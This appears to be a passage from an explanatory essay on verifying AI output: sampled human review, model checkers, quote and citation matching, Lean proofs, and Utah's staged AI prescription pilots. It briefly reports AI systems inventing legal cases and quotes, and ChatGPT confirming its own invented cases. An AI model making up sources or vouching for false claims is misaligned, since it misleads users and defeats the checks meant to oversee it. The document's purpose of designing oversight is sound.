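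The guarantee also applies to drafts on average, so a company that mostly gets easy requests could meet the 90% target while failing on most of the hard ones. A stricter guarantee needs more checked drafts. For a 99% guarantee, 99 are enough only if the software uses the highest cut-off, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. People have to check those drafts carefully, because a false claim they mark as true weakens the guarantee without anyone noticing.

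### A second model as the checker

A second model can read every draft in seconds, and it costs little because it writes only a verdict. It costs more if it also looks things up, but even the web-searching agent in *VEX-Bench* cost far less per article than the $3 for a person's review in the letters example.

A company needs to know what share of the wrong drafts a checker stops and how many good drafts it stops along with them. The checker's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show either. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a checker that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but stops none of the wrong drafts. Suppose another checker stops 40 of the 50 wrong drafts and 100 good ones. It agrees with the experts only 89% of the time, but it finds as many wrong drafts as the score in the letters example, and people have to read only 140 drafts instead of 300.

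A model that checks drafts may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them. In Mata v. Avianca, ChatGPT confirmed that cases it had invented were real. If a checker stops 80% of 50 wrong drafts, 10 remain. A second checker that stops 80% of those would leave only 2, but if it learned from much the same text and has the same gaps, all 10 could remain. Using a model from a different developer may help, though both models may have learned from the same false web page.

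It is safer to give the checker something the writing model didn't have, such as the patient's record or search results. Even then, the checker has to use that information, which the model in Lijo's experiment did less often when it expected few errors. A company can test a checking model on a thousand planted errors overnight, which would exhaust a human reviewer.

### Matching quotes and citations to their sources

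Ordinary software can do some checks better than a person or a model. To check a quote, a program searches the source for the same words, ignoring differences in punctuation and spacing. This check would have stopped the invented quotes in the New York Times and Ars Technica. The program needs the source, so the writer has to supply a link or a transcript for each quote. A newspaper could refuse to publish a quote without one.

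For Rosenbaum's book on truth, a program with access to the sources could have cleared most of the accurate quotes. An editor would then have had to review only the faulty ones and some false alarms, such as quotes the author had translated or shortened. The check is quick enough that the publisher could repeat it on the final file, after any edits by a person or a model.

A match shows only that the words occur in the source. The speaker may not have meant them seriously or may have taken them back in the next sentence, and the source may have misquoted the speaker.

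References are harder to match than quotes. At the rate in *Testing Our Foundations*, a person has to check about 15 flagged references for each one confirmed as invented. That is a reasonable amount of work if the software flags one or two per paper. The software can also miss invented references, for instance by accepting a Google Scholar record like the one for Tay's nonexistent paper as proof that a paper exists.

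Finding a cited paper does not show that it supports the sentence that cites it. Software can fetch the paper and have a model compare the two, but that check again relies on a model's judgement, with its weaknesses. A sensible division is to use software to check whether the work exists and have a person check whether the most important claims follow from it.

### Formal proof

A small program called a proof checker can verify mathematical proofs, and proofs of some properties of software, without anyone reading them. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker tests every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. It doesn't estimate how plausible the steps are, so it makes no difference whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote them.

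In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it. At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 18 years to read Claude's version.

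People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose somebody wrote Fermat's theorem in Lean and mistakenly required a, b and c all to be odd. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so this version has a proof of a few lines, and the checker would correctly accept it even though it doesn't prove Fermat's theorem. A person has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions behind the proof. For a famous theorem, this is a short text that many mathematicians can examine.

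Software is harder because someone first has to decide what a program should do. Anthropic and its partner Theorem avoided much of this problem by starting from existing tests (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They used 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can try only some of the possible inputs, but Claude turned them into proofs that cover every input up to a fixed size, and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

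EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points at which the tests enter the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one kind of processor running Linux. They establish that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't establish that its results are correct, so a library that finished this way but added up a bill incorrectly would pass.

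Even so, nobody has to read the proofs, which average about 750,000 lines for each entry point. As Liang predicted, this weakens the link between the size of a task and the human effort it needs. Some link remains because larger programs need more statements about what they should do, and people have to get those right.

Few other drafts can be checked this way. A program can prove that the figures in a financial report add up, but it can't prove that a reply to a worried patient is good, because there is no formal statement of what makes one good.

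### Releasing output in stages

When no lookup or proof can show whether an output is right, an organisation can start by reviewing everything and review less as its confidence grows. Utah is trying this with acne prescriptions. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues first prescriptions to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system selects a treatment from a list people approved in advance. It prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

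ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed on. ABC gives the sample as 10% of prescriptions each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample and mentions only one doctor in the first stage.

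Only the first stage is review in the strict sense, because later on the patient has the prescription before a doctor sees it. The question is whether the early stages would reveal an error that is rare but serious. If an error affects a share e of prescriptions, the chance that it doesn't occur in n of them is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for the first 100 patients, for the first 500, and for a 10% sample of 9,000 later prescriptions. (The 9,000 is an assumption, equal to 1,000 a month for the nine months or so that remain after the first two stages.)

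| How often the error occurs | Not seen in the first 100 | Not seen in the first 500 | Not seen in a later sample of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 91% |

The first two stages are therefore very likely to reveal a common error, but they will probably miss one that affects one patient in 1,000. In the third stage, that error would affect about nine of the 9,000 patients, with a 41% chance that the sample includes none of them.

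These figures assume that a doctor recognises every error they see. If each of the two doctors in the first stage caught only a third of the errors, as in Biro's study, and they missed errors independently of each other, together they would catch five in nine. The chance that the first stage misses an error that occurs one time in 1,000 would then rise from 90% to 95%.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. Even if 500 patients had no serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. The agreement target has the same weakness as it does for a model checker, because a system can reach 95% and still fail in the cases where the choice matters. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot.

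For mild acne, these risks may be acceptable. An unsuitable cream usually does little harm, patients can message a doctor, and a doctor should hear about a bad skin reaction even if the case isn't in the sample. A cream that doesn't work is more likely to go unnoticed. The same 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill one person in 1,000 if the system chose it wrongly.

The state also keeps much of the cost of errors with the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability to its users for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. Catalini and colleagues recommend this sort of incentive. The agreement waives only state rules, though, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether the system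 needs approval from the federal drug regulator.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that in the renewal pilot's longer trial period, doctors authorise renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and check them afterwards for the next 1,000. Healthesystems reports that they then check 5–10% each month. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 29% chance of not occurring among those 1,250 patients, compared with 61% among the 500 in the acne pilot's trial period.

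In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the project only after it began, called for its immediate suspension. The state kept the project running and set up a joint working group with the board. The state had heard of no serious safety incidents in the first three months, and it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases. Seven months after the start, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal.
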